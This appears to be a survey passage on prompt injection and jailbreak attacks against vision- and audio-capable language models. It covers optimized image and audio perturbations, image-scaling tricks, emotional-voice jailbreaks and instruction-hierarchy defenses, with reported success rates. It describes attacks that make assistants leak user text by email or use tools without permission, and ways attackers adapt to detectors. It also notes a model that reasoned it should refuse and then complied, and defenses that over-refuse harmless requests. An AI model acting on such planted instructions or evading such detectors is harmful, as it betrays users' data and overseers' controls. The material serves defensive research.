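In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied images that take control of a model while an honest user is typing. They imagined an assistant that reads web pages, has access to private data and can send email. With full access to LLaVA's weights, they optimized images over a large collection of ordinary user instructions, so each image would work whatever the user asked. The goals included making the model output an exact sentence containing a link and making it copy the user's text into a command that would email that text to the attacker. The table shows success rates on instructions not used in the optimization.

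| What the attacker could change | Exact sentence (%) | Leaked text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, budget 2/255 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole image, budget 4/255 | 94 | 80 |
| Whole image, budget 16/255 | 99 | 90 |
| Fixed patch, 7% of the image | 95 | 4 |
| Fixed patch, 20% of the image | 100 | 92 |
| Moving patch, 51% of the image | 98 | 0 |
| Moving patch, 80% of the image | 99 | 36 |
| 32 optimized text tokens | 13.5 | 0 |

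The attack becomes visible in the output as a link or an email command, so a system that asks the user before sending anything could stop the leak without analyzing the image.

More complicated goals needed larger changes to the image. Bailey and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, including on related questions such as which river runs past it. They succeeded 85% of the time with no limit on how much the pixels could change, but only 5% of the time when each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range.

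None of the images that Bailey and colleagues tested for transfer worked on a model that was not used to optimize them. One image controlled LLaVA 99.8% of the time, a second model 80.6%, and a third 0%. The attack lowered the loss on the third model somewhat, so they thought optimizing against a larger group of models might help. Schaeffer and colleagues' later results on jailbreaks make that less likely. Optimized prompt injection thus seems to face much the same obstacle as optimized jailbreaks when the target is an independently trained closed model.

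Earlier in 2023, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues had hidden instructions in images and sounds. They got models to repeat text chosen by the attacker. They also tried to make an image's embeddings match those of a written instruction, but according to Bailey and colleagues, this failed because of the modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions. Bailey and colleagues ran into the same problem, so they optimized for the model's output instead.

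### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Many systems shrink a large picture before the model receives it. Shrinking merges groups of pixels, and an attacker can arrange them so that the smaller picture shows an instruction that nobody can read at full size. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) on products including Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio and Gemini's command-line tool, and extracted user data from some of them. This is a typographic attack, so a text classifier could recognize the instruction, but only if the text extractor runs on the shrunken picture, because it finds nothing in the original upload.

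Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how much shrinking such an attack needs when the attacker doesn't know how the target processes images. They generated 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and counted an attack as successful if a model missed the hidden text at full size but reported it in a smaller copy. The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. Even 336 pixels is far smaller than the 896-pixel images that Gemma 3's encoder takes in. Trail of Bits' results on real products show that the danger is greater when an attacker can tailor the picture to a particular scaling step.

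Ordinary image processing, such as compression and blurring, didn't remove the text. In a separate test on a small open model, it left the attack's success rate between 67% and 69%, compared with 68% without it. This is unsurprising, since the attacker built the pictures to survive a much harsher loss of detail. Zhao and colleagues got better results with a detector that compares the full-size picture with nine smaller copies and rejects it if text consistently appears only in the copies. The detector cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after one round of attacks adapted to it. It rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, though so small a sample can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

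A simpler remedy is to stop shrinking pictures and limit the size of uploads instead. CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* reports that Trail of Bits recommends this, along with showing users the exact picture the model will receive and requiring confirmation before sensitive actions.

### Agents that read screens

A computer-use agent takes a screenshot of the page, decides where to click or what to type, and then takes another. A third party rarely controls the whole screen but may control an advertisement or a product photograph. Bailey and colleagues imitated this situation with patches that covered part of an image. When the patch stayed in one place, 7% of the image was enough to make the model write a sentence the attacker had chosen. When its position varied, as it would when a user scrolls, the attacker needed about half the image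 for the same result and still couldn't extract the user's text. These figures come from a 2023 model whose weights the attacker had, and they measure the model's written output, not an agent's actions on a live page.

Zhao and colleagues did measure actions. They placed their pictures on web pages and ran two agents, one based on Gemini 3 Flash and one on GPT-4o. The Gemini agent reported the hidden text in 68% of cases and the GPT-4o agent in 30%, but they took an action that served the attacker in only 4.0% and 3.7%, compared with baseline rates of 2.3% and 1.7%. If each figure covers the same 300 pictures, the difference is five or six cases per agent, which is too few to be strong evidence of an effect.

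An attacker can make an agent misdescribe an image without getting it to follow any instruction. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, a page of smartwatch search results in which they had replaced one product photograph with a photograph of a candy watch, altered to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than its competitors. This single demonstration gives no success rate, but it shows a gap in defenses against prompt injection, because the altered photograph contained no instruction to detect and the user had asked for a watch recommendation.

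## Attacks through audio

An attacker who controls a recording can optimize it by gradient descent, just like an image. But recordings often contain speech, which gives text defenses more words to examine than a photograph does.

### How sound differs from pictures

A recording takes up more soft tokens the longer it lasts. At the Gemma 4 design's rate of 25 per second, a fifteen-second recording takes up 375 tokens and a ten-minute one takes up 15,000. An attacker who can alter only a short stretch of a long recording still controls hundreds of tokens, but the rest of the recording also influences the model's output.

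A loud sound keeps people from hearing quieter ones close to it in pitch or time, an effect known as masking. An attacker can calculate how much extra sound would go unheard at each moment and keep the perturbation below that level. The maximum norm ignores masking, since it allows the same change in a silent pause as in a loud chord. Masking also helps defenders, because a system can discard sound that nobody hears, as MP3 compression does. The attack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not use masking, because earlier work had found that simple filtering removes perturbations hidden this way.

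An attacker can send a recording to a model as a file or play it aloud near a microphone. Playing it aloud adds echo, background noise and loudspeaker distortion, any of which may spoil a finely tuned perturbation. Models that process sound directly can also pick up tone, accent and emotion in speech. Older voice assistants transcribe speech first and pass only the text to a language model, so tone never reaches the model.

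In 2018 Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that a speech recognizer transcribed them as text of their choice. In 2019 two other groups used auditory masking to make such changes harder to hear. Researchers later adapted these methods to language models that accept sound. Attacking these models is harder in some respects, because the attacker has to steer an open-ended reply instead of a transcript and may control only part of the input.

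### What a transcript would catch

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) sort attacks into four layers in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. The last column below is an inference about a defense they did not test, a speech recognizer placed in front of a text filter.

| Layer | What the attacker changes | What the transcript would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The words, for example by wrapping a request in a story | The whole attack |
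| Acoustic | The delivery, such as accent, emotion or speed, and sometimes the language | The request, without its delivery |
| Signal | The waveform, by optimization or by ordinary processing such as added echo | Usually the original words, without the perturbation |
| Embedding | The encoder's output or the model's speech tokens, usually through a crafted recording | Probably the original words, if the recognizer is unaffected |

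The filter is about as likely to catch a semantic attack as it would be if the request were typed. It should also work well against many acoustic and signal attacks, because the recordings still contain the harmful request in words. Feng and colleagues used the speech recognizer Whisper to check that their altered recordings remained intelligible. In a sample of 160 recordings with processed waveforms, the average word error rate was 1.9%. For requests spoken in different voices and languages, the average was below 6% in nine of ten languages and 29% in Italian. A filter that blocks the typed request in the same language should therefore block most of these recordings.

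A transcript helps much less when the words are harmless and only the perturbation carries the attack. Music with an optimized signal in it may produce an empty transcript, or just the lyrics. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, built a perturbation that works across recordings and speakers and makes the open model Qwen2-Audio produce outputs they chose. They needed access to its audio encoder but not to its language model. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, so the same perturbation might also disrupt a Whisper transcript. This could reveal the attack by garbling the text, or hide words that the filter needed.

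### Ten open models compared

Feng and colleagues converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from a text benchmark into synthetic speech and gave them to ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They tested two defenses: VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper that screens the recording, and the defensive prompt, a system instruction that tells the model which spoken requests to refuse. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten models.

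| | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack success* | | | |
| Plain spoken request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Typed-style jailbreak, read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Request framed as a story or role | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Varied delivery, best of 20 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Processed waveform, best of 20 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
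| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The two "best of 20" rows aren't comparable with the others, because the attacker had twenty tries instead of one. The models always gave their most likely answer, so replaying the same recording wouldn't have helped, and the extra successes came from varying the audio. But if the twenty versions had worked independently, a success rate of about 3% each would have been enough to reach 45.8%. That figure shows that a persistent attacker often finds some version that works, but not that an unfamiliar accent or an emotional voice usually weakens a model's refusals.

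VoiceShield almost eliminated jailbreaks that were read aloud but had little effect on those with varied delivery. Language may explain part of this failure, since only 283 of the 2,000 recordings with varied delivery were in English. A text filter that covers all ten languages might do better on their transcripts.

The defensive prompt worked better against most attacks, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Some of those requests deliberately touch on subjects such as drugs or fraud, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Models also differed in how often they refused requests before any defense was added. Voxtral Small refused 1% of harmless requests, and attacks on it succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 56% and 5% for MOSS-Audio 4B.

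Neither defense slowed the models much. VoiceShield took 0.14 seconds per request, and blocking a request saved the time the model would have spent replying. A plain request took 3.3 seconds, while the story attack took about 12 and the attack using twenty versions of a recording took about 75. A minute's delay won't deter many attackers. Twenty versions of one request in a row are easier for a service to notice than a single request, but this comparison didn't test that.

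Feng and colleagues also review defenses they did not test, including guards that check sound and text together, noise added to the recording, and changes to the model's activations while it replies. The original papers report results on different models and attacks, so their success rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

In auditory prompt injection, a third party alters a recording before an honest user asks an assistant to work with it, for example to summarize a meeting or identify a song. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied this with an attack they call AudioHijack. The attacker knows the model's weights but cannot see or change the user's request. The attacker's goals ranged from making the model claim that it heard nothing to making it use tools without permission, for example to email the user's calendar to a stranger.

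They attacked 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. To make a recording work whatever the user asked, they optimized it over 100 typed and spoken requests and then tested it on 100 others. Success rates averaged 84% to 94% for the five kinds of misbehavior that didn't involve tools. On the three models that could use tools, unauthorized tool use succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average. Success rates changed little when user requests were longer. Optimizing over many requests was important. On one model, recordings optimized for a single request worked on only 18% to 65% of new ones.

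Ten of the models receive sound at least partly as continuous vectors, and three receive it only as discrete codes. Two of those three have more than 16,000 codes and were about as vulnerable as the rest. The third, SpeechGPT, has 1,000 codes, and attack success rates on it ranged from 15% to 42%.

The attack weakened as the altered stretch became a smaller part of the recording. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made Gemma 3n report hearing nothing 97% of the time, but altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip did so only 58% of the time. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

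The paper describes its changes to the recordings as imperceptible, but it relies on signal measurements and did not test human listeners. AudioHijack shapes the changes to resemble the echo of a room. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard quality scale that ends at about 4.5, compared with 2.23 for the best simpler method. However, the echo-like version was scored against the original recording with ordinary echo already added. The measurements suggest that the result resembles speech in an echoing room, but they don't show that a listener who knew the original would miss the difference.

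The recordings went to the models as files, so it is unknown whether the attack survives real playback. In this group of studies, only *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a playback result. Qian and Li played emotional speech from a smartphone one metre from the microphone in a quiet room. The speech still drew some harmful answers, but fewer than the same files did when sent directly. The paper gives no counts. Emotion in a voice probably survives playback in a room much better than an optimized perturbation would. Feng and colleagues cite an attack by Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues that was optimized for physical playback. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the attacker's signal has to mix with the user's live speech and the sounds of the room.

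Chen, Wang and colleagues tried several defenses. Warning the model about injected instructions lowered the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most goals. Asking the model to check whether its own reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of clean recordings. Distorting the recording and looking for a change in the model's predictions detected attacks little better than chance.

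A detector that examined the model's attention, meaning how much weight the model gave to the recording and to the user's request, did much better. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. However, AudioHijack is optimized to draw attention to the recording, so an attacker can reduce the signal the detector relies on. When the researchers reduced it, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

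### Where one audio jailbreak acts

A defender could filter out a narrow range of pitches or monitor a single layer of the network if an attack depended on either one. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, looked for either dependence in AdvWave-P, an attack that adds an optimized perturbation to a spoken harmful request. Qwen2-Audio complied with 0.8% of 520 such requests without the perturbation and 76.7% with it. A comparison with human labels suggests that the automatic judge undercounted and that the true rate with the perturbation is closer to 87%.

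Researchers divided an adversarial perturbation to speech into eight frequency bands and deleted one band at a time, leaving the speech untouched. Deleting the highest band cut the attack's success rate to 5%, but this doesn't establish that the attack acts at high frequencies, because the bands contained different amounts of the perturbation's energy. Energy alone predicted almost the whole ranking of the bands by the effect of deleting them, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When the researchers redrew the bands to contain equal energy, deleting any one of them left a success rate between 7% and 16%. A finer division singled out a narrow band just below 8,000 Hz, but the researchers had no control that removed a comparable part of the perturbation elsewhere, so it remains unclear whether that band is especially important.

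This perturbation was fragile, but not because of any one frequency band. A fixed filter would still be a poor defense. It would also remove part of the speech, which the experiment avoided doing, and an attacker could optimize a new perturbation for the remaining frequencies. In a pilot with 20 requests, new perturbations confined to one or two of the tested bands succeeded at most 40% of the time, while those allowed to use about half of the spectrum's components, chosen at random, succeeded 86% of the time on average.

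The search through the network's layers was also inconclusive, because it found only correlations, which can't show which layer causes the model to comply. Deleting a band shifts the model's internal vectors for the sound, and the attack was more likely to fail when the shift was larger, even after controlling for the band's energy. This association grew stronger with depth, from a coefficient of 0.63 where the sound enters the language model to 0.93 at layer 30 of 32.

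To test for a cause, Chen, Kim and colleagues copied the internal vectors from a successful attack, one layer at a time, into a run in which they had deleted a band. This restored the jailbreak 83% of the time at the entrance to the language model and never from layer 18 onward. The test used only 12 requests. It is also limited because the rest of the sequence has already absorbed information from the damaged sound by the later layers, so repairing the sound's own vectors there may come too late. For this attack, a classifier that examined the input detected perturbations just as well as a probe of the internal vectors did, so monitoring a deeper layer would not have improved detection.

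### The same words in a different voice

Attacks that change the speaking style need no gradients or optimized waveform. Qian and Li kept the words of 95 harmful requests fixed and changed how a synthetic voice delivered them. Qwen2-Audio complied with 4 requests in a neutral voice and 38 in a panicked one. Adding emotional words to requests spoken in a flat voice produced only 11 successes, so the sound had more effect than the wording. Recordings of real people acting panicked succeeded in 25 of 60 cases. All the synthetic recordings were set to the same loudness, but each style could change pitch, speed and other features together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

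A text filter on an accurate transcript would treat the panicked request exactly like the neutral one, because the words are identical in every version. Qian and Li's pilot defense combines a text check with checks on the voice and the reply. A version that works without access to the model's internals cut the attack success rate from 46% to 6% and refused 2.8% of harmless emotional speech. Removing the text check weakened the defense more than removing either of the other checks. Attackers who adapted to the defense pushed the success rate above 10%, and one component of the defense also helped judge the results, so the true protection may be weaker.

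*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined speaking style with deceptive wording and reached a 98% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash after 30 rounds of refinement. The same procedure reached 90% with an ordinary voice, so most of the success came from the wording and the repeated attempts. With plain harmful requests, an urgent voice raised compliance only from 4.3% to 5.6% for Gemini and from 1.0% to 1.6% for GPT-4o Realtime. These effects are far smaller than the one on Qwen2-Audio, and too small to distinguish from chance with a few hundred requests.

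### Commercial voice systems

The best evidence that optimized recordings work on commercial services comes from services that run open models. Chen, Wang and colleagues took AudioHijack recordings that had succeeded on their own copies of two open models and sent them to the versions hosted by Microsoft and Mistral. The recordings succeeded 53% to 98% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4 model and 52% to 97% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini, depending on the goal. These rates would be lower if they included recordings that had failed locally. Still, the results show that an attacker can prepare a working recording on a private copy without knowing the exact wording of the service's instructions to the model.

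The same recordings from Voxtral Mini succeeded 14% to 65% of the time on Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different, larger language model. That is more transfer than Schaeffer and colleagues found for image jailbreaks, where a shared encoder made little difference. The two Voxtral models come from one developer, which may have helped. AdvWave-P perturbations built on either of two less closely related open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, had no effect on the other.

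None of these studies tested an optimized waveform on a model whose developer keeps both the encoder and the language model secret. The results on such models come from intelligible speech. Qian and Li's attack, which could choose among six speaking styles, succeeded on 15 of 95 requests to GPT-4o, compared with 44 on Qwen2-Audio. Success rates on open models therefore probably overstate the danger to closed ones, at least for attacks that vary speaking style. Feng and colleagues add that a deployed service may have its own safety layers and process speech as a continuous stream, and that their tests of open models reproduced neither condition.

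Closed models are more exposed to errors about what a recording contains. Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, used misleading questions and inserted synthetic speech to make models report sounds or events that weren't there. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 95% on the open model Audio Flamingo 3. As with altered photographs, refusal training doesn't help. A transcript would reveal the inserted speech, but a filter for harmful content wouldn't block a harmless sentence, such as one about a dog barking.

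## Instruction hierarchies when instructions arrive as images or sound

Most of the defenses described so far inspect a model's inputs or outputs, but developers train an instruction hierarchy into the model itself. The hierarchy ranks instructions by source, with the developer's system message above the user's request and the user's request above anything in a web page or file. Because the model does the ranking, it could in principle rank an instruction in a photograph or a recording, which a perplexity filter cannot do. Whether it does so in practice depends largely on what the training covered.

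### How developers train a hierarchy

Special tokens in a chat model's input mark each message as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to act on these role markers, using two kinds of example.

When instructions were compatible, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them in messages of different rank. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. When instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The researchers treated every instruction found while browsing as one to ignore. They had a second language model plant commands in search results, and the correct answer was the one the model would have given from the original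 results.

The trained model resisted attacks much better than a version trained without these examples. The largest gain, 63%, was in protecting the system message from users who tried to extract it. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

More recent training, described by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) in *IH-Challenge*, raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. But many models still lack a dependable hierarchy even for text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicting instructions about formatting and style, and found that some favored the system message, some the user, and some were unaffected by which message an instruction came in.

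The method depends on accurate role markers, but *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that software around a model can mislabel outside content as the user's. The method also needs training examples that resemble the conflicts the model will face, and nearly all of the examples are text. Wallace and colleagues used only text and left images and audio to future work. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) still relies on pairs of text-processing instructions. A picture is part of a marked message, so the model receives its soft tokens together with a role, but the model has little training in applying that role to words it reads in a picture.

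It is also unclear what rank a picture should have. Wallace and colleagues compared their training with a prompt that listed priorities, which ranked instructions in images or audio below the user's messages but above text from tools. This ranks some instructions by format instead of source, so a command in a screenshot of a web page could outrank the same command in the page's text. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* was more cautious. By default, models were to treat instructions in "multimodal data" as information, not orders. That can only be a default, because a user who photographs a worksheet and types "do this" wants the model to follow the instructions in the picture.

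### An instruction to rank, or none at all

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's task into three stages: identifying the instructions in its input, deciding which take priority, and writing a response that follows that decision. An instruction written in a picture can cause a failure at any stage. The model may not recognize it as an instruction, may give it the wrong rank, or may correctly rank it below another instruction but follow it anyway.

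An optimized perturbation can change a model's behavior without containing any instruction for the model to identify, so training the model to rank instructions better gives no obvious protection. An attacker with the weights can also compute gradients through the trained model and use them to optimize a perturbation against the hierarchy training itself.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested written instructions and optimized noise on an image-editing agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-VL. Instructions written in the picture succeeded less than 6% of the time. Noise optimized with full access to the model's weights, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, pulled the agent's plan toward the attacker's goal in 94% of cases, compared with 3% for random noise. A model can therefore ignore nearly all instructions written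 in a picture and still be easy to control through its pixels. The optimized noise transferred poorly to other models, succeeding at most 14% of the time on another open model and about 1% on GPT-4o.

Neither Wallace and colleagues nor the image-training study described next tested optimized pixels. Their results concern instructions that a model can read.

### Training on requests written in images

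Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, asked whether hierarchy training on text carries over to images. They started with the text-only data of *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025). Each of the 7,192 examples pairs a system message, such as a demand for exactly three paragraphs, with a user request that either fits it or conflicts with it. A program checks the answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for following the system message when the two conflict and the user request otherwise.

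The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three ways. The first used the original text, the second used the same examples with each user request drawn as black text in a plain image, and the third used half of each set, keeping the total number of examples the same. None of the training data concerned safety.

The tests were jailbreaks in which the image contained the user's own harmful request. In the plain test, the request was written in the image. In the split test, the model had to combine the image with typed text to work out the request, and in the mirrored test it also had to read reversed writing. All the trained models received a safety prompt that included an instruction to apply the rules to any request they decoded. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

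| Model | Plain | Split | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *4 billion parameters* | | | |
| No prompt, no training | 28.0 | 29.0 | 11.2 |
| Safety prompt only | 13.8 | 27.0 | 21.6 |
| Prompt and text training | 9.8 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| Prompt and image training | 8.5 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Prompt and mixed training | 0.0 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| *8 billion parameters* | | | |
| No prompt, no training | 4.2 | 13.2 | 24.3 |
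| Safety prompt only | 0.0 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Prompt and text training | 0.0 | 5.4 | 17.6 |
| Prompt and image training | 0.0 | 4.2 | 19.3 |
| Prompt and mixed training | 0.0 | 4.4 | 15.3 |

Text training also helped against plain images and split requests, but on the smaller model the success rate of mirrored attacks rose from 11.2% to 29.2%. The safety prompt alone had raised it to 21.6%, so the training accounted for less than half of the increase. Mixed training lowered the rate to 8.1%, which is not significantly different from the original 11.2%, so on this test it mostly reversed the increase caused by the prompt.

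Mixed training had the best results overall, but on the larger model, image training did better on split requests by one response in 500. The three kinds of training did not differ significantly there, so the evidence for adding images comes mainly from the smaller model. On mirrored text, the larger model did best with the prompt and no training. That comparison is slightly biased toward the prompt because the rates exclude cases in which the model couldn't decode the writing, which happened much more often without training. Over all 500 cases, the prompt alone still did better, with 8.2% against 14.6%.

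The scoring adds some uncertainty. An automatic judge rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The judge agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 responses and missed 12 of the 43 that people considered unsafe. After mixed training, another 20% of the larger model's responses to split requests scored a 4, meaning they were partly harmful but counted as failed attacks.

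Training on requests that conflicted with the system message mattered more than training on images. When Sansoterra and colleagues trained the smaller model only on image requests consistent with the system message, the success rate of plain attacks still fell to zero, but split attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time and mirrored attacks 24.2%. This training taught the model to read requests from images, but not when to refuse them.

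A model may recognize a conflict between instructions and still act wrongly. After mixed training, the larger model's written reasoning covered how the system message related to the user's request in 95% of mirrored cases, but about 15% of the attacks worked. In some of the successful attacks, the model wrote that it should refuse the decoded request and then fulfilled it.

The training helped less with a web agent asked to carry out harmful tasks. Mixed training reduced attack success from 26.0% to 18.0%, while a safety prompt alone reduced it to 23.2%. The agent completed only about a quarter of harmless tasks with or without the training, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was not very capable. Mixed training also lowered the larger model's score on a broad knowledge test from 82.6% to 79.1%.

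### Models prefer typed instructions

A study from the same month appears to point the other way. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German, with one typed and the other written in an image. The models nearly always obeyed either instruction when it was given alone, but all six favored the typed one when given both. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed instruction about twice as often as the one in the image, and Kimi K2.6 about 300 times as often.

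Zhang and colleagues used this preference to defend against prompt injection. Their software converts every tool output into an image before the model reads it, and leaves the system message and the user's request as text. The model can still read a web page or an email, but it is less likely to follow any command planted there because the command arrives as an image.

In this defense, the attacker supplies a string and the software draws it as an image in a fixed font. The attacker can change the image only by changing characters, so they can't use gradient descent on individual pixels.

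The defense made none of the ten models more vulnerable to seven fixed attack templates, and it made most of them much less vulnerable. On one benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64.3% for Grok 4.3. Zhang and colleagues then ran two automated attacks that adapted to the defense and paid seven experts for 144 hours of attempts. They replayed every successful attack in both forms on a set of banking tasks, and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked.

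| Model | Untrusted content as text (%) | Untrusted content as images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are impressive, given how easily adaptive attacks have broken other defenses. The gain was about one task each for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were already hard to attack, and almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

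Stronger attacks than those in the table may well exist. In one test on GPT-5.4 mini, an automated search for image attacks reached a success rate of 4.0%, but an attack found for text and then drawn as an image reached 21.3%. The image search had missed attacks that worked, much as early text optimizers did on GPT-2. The table includes both kinds of attack, but the gap suggests the search was far from exhaustive.

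The drop in performance depends on the task. On customer-service tasks, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On 100 software-repair tasks, Kimi K2.6 did as well as before, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 9 points and GPT-5.4 mini lost 10. Editing code often requires copying a line exactly, so one misread character can make the edit fail. Models also misread long numbers, including bank account numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly copied 92.7% of words containing digits, email addresses or links when reading from images, compared with 100% when reading from text. API charges rose by about 26% to 55%.

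Misreading could make the defense look more effective than it is, since a transfer to a garbled account number doesn't count as a successful attack. When Zhang and colleagues also counted attempts with wrong details, the success rate of attacks through images rose by at most 6.2 points, so misreading explains only a little of the protection.

Delivering the untrusted text as synthetic speech also cut attack success, from 27.3% to 1.3% on one model and from 50.5% to 15.8% on another. Zhang and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, because generating speech adds delay and expense.

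They attribute the preference for text to training. Developers mostly use typed examples to teach models to follow instructions, and use images mainly as things for the model to describe. On Qwen3.5-9B, instruction training raised the success rate of text injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, and of image injections from zero to 4.8%. But another model already had a large gap before this training, so the training seems to widen the gap without being its only cause.

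Fine-tuning may weaken this protection. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on harmless instructions drawn as images, the success rate of injections through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. They did not fine-tune a comparison model on the same instructions as text, so part of the rise may have occurred because the models became more likely to follow instructions of any kind. Still, developers who train agents to work from screenshots could reduce the protection without meaning to.

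Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks in which the attacker supplies the image, and state that their defense does not protect against them. A screenshot, a scanned document or a photograph is already in the form the defense would produce. Telling a model to treat text in images as data isn't a reliable substitute, since *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that no such simple defense brought attacks close to zero on all three commercial models tested.

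### Refusing harm and obeying strangers

These findings are compatible because the two studies involve different attackers. Zhang and colleagues argue that refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviors, and that both are weaker for images. Weaker refusal helps a malicious user who puts a harmful request in a picture, but weaker instruction following makes it harder for a third party to plant an instruction there, because that instruction has to compete with what the user typed.

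In the jailbreak tests, the user's typed text did not conflict with the picture. In the split and mirrored tests, the user asked the model to work out the request in the picture and carry it out, so the typed safety prompt there had to counter typed instructions as well as the picture. This may be why the prompt worked well against plain images but did little against split requests.

The two approaches could still interfere with each other. Half of the examples in Sansoterra and colleagues' image training reward the model for following an instruction it reads in a picture, which is similar to the fine-tuning that made injections more successful. The other half, in which the system message takes priority, may offset this. Their safety prompt also tells the model to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. That is correct for a picture the user uploaded, but in a screenshot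 of a stranger's web page, it gives the stranger's instructions the same priority as the user's. Sansoterra and colleagues did not test instructions planted by third parties, so it is unknown whether their training makes prompt injection easier.

Training could address this by showing the model the same picture of an instruction twice, once in a user's message, where the model should follow the instruction, and once in a tool's output, where it should not. The model would then have to rely on the instruction's source instead of its format.

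### Signs an agent should obey

A strict rule against following any text in images would make some agents dangerous, because a robot or a car has to respond to warnings that its user may not have seen. But an agent that sees a sign in its surroundings can't always tell whether the sign should affect what it does, a problem Chang and colleagues call trust-boundary confusion. The words "turn right" may direct a car around an obstacle, belong to an advertisement, or come from someone who wants the car to leave the road.

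One study tested seven models as image-editing agents and as planners for a household robot. Some pictures contained helpful text, such as a copyright notice or a wet paint warning, and others contained misleading instructions. Most models could read the text well, but that did not mean they used it sensibly. An agent based on GPT-5 ignored nearly all of the text. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet paid more attention to it, but also followed more of the misleading instructions.

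For an image-editing agent based on GPT-4o, a filter that removed every instruction found in the image reduced the success rate of misleading text from 7.8% to zero, but it also reduced the use of helpful text from 55.9% to zero.

Chang and colleagues instead divided the work among three calls to a model. The first lists any text or symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and judges whether the text or symbols are helpful or misleading. The third uses that judgment to decide whether to follow them or the user, and plans the action. Misleading text succeeded 1.1% of the time, and the agent acted on 99.0% of helpful text. Most other models improved similarly, but one based on DeepSeek acted on only 38% of the helpful text.

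The middle step was essential. When the system listed the text in the picture without judging it, misleading instructions succeeded more often on six of the seven models, rising from 5.5% to 36.0% on Gemini and from 11.5% to 29.1% on Claude. This fits the models' preference for typed instructions, because transcription puts a planted command in the form they obey more readily. Transcription may also simply draw attention to the command. Either way, extracting text from images for a filter to check carries a risk if the extracted text then goes to the model.

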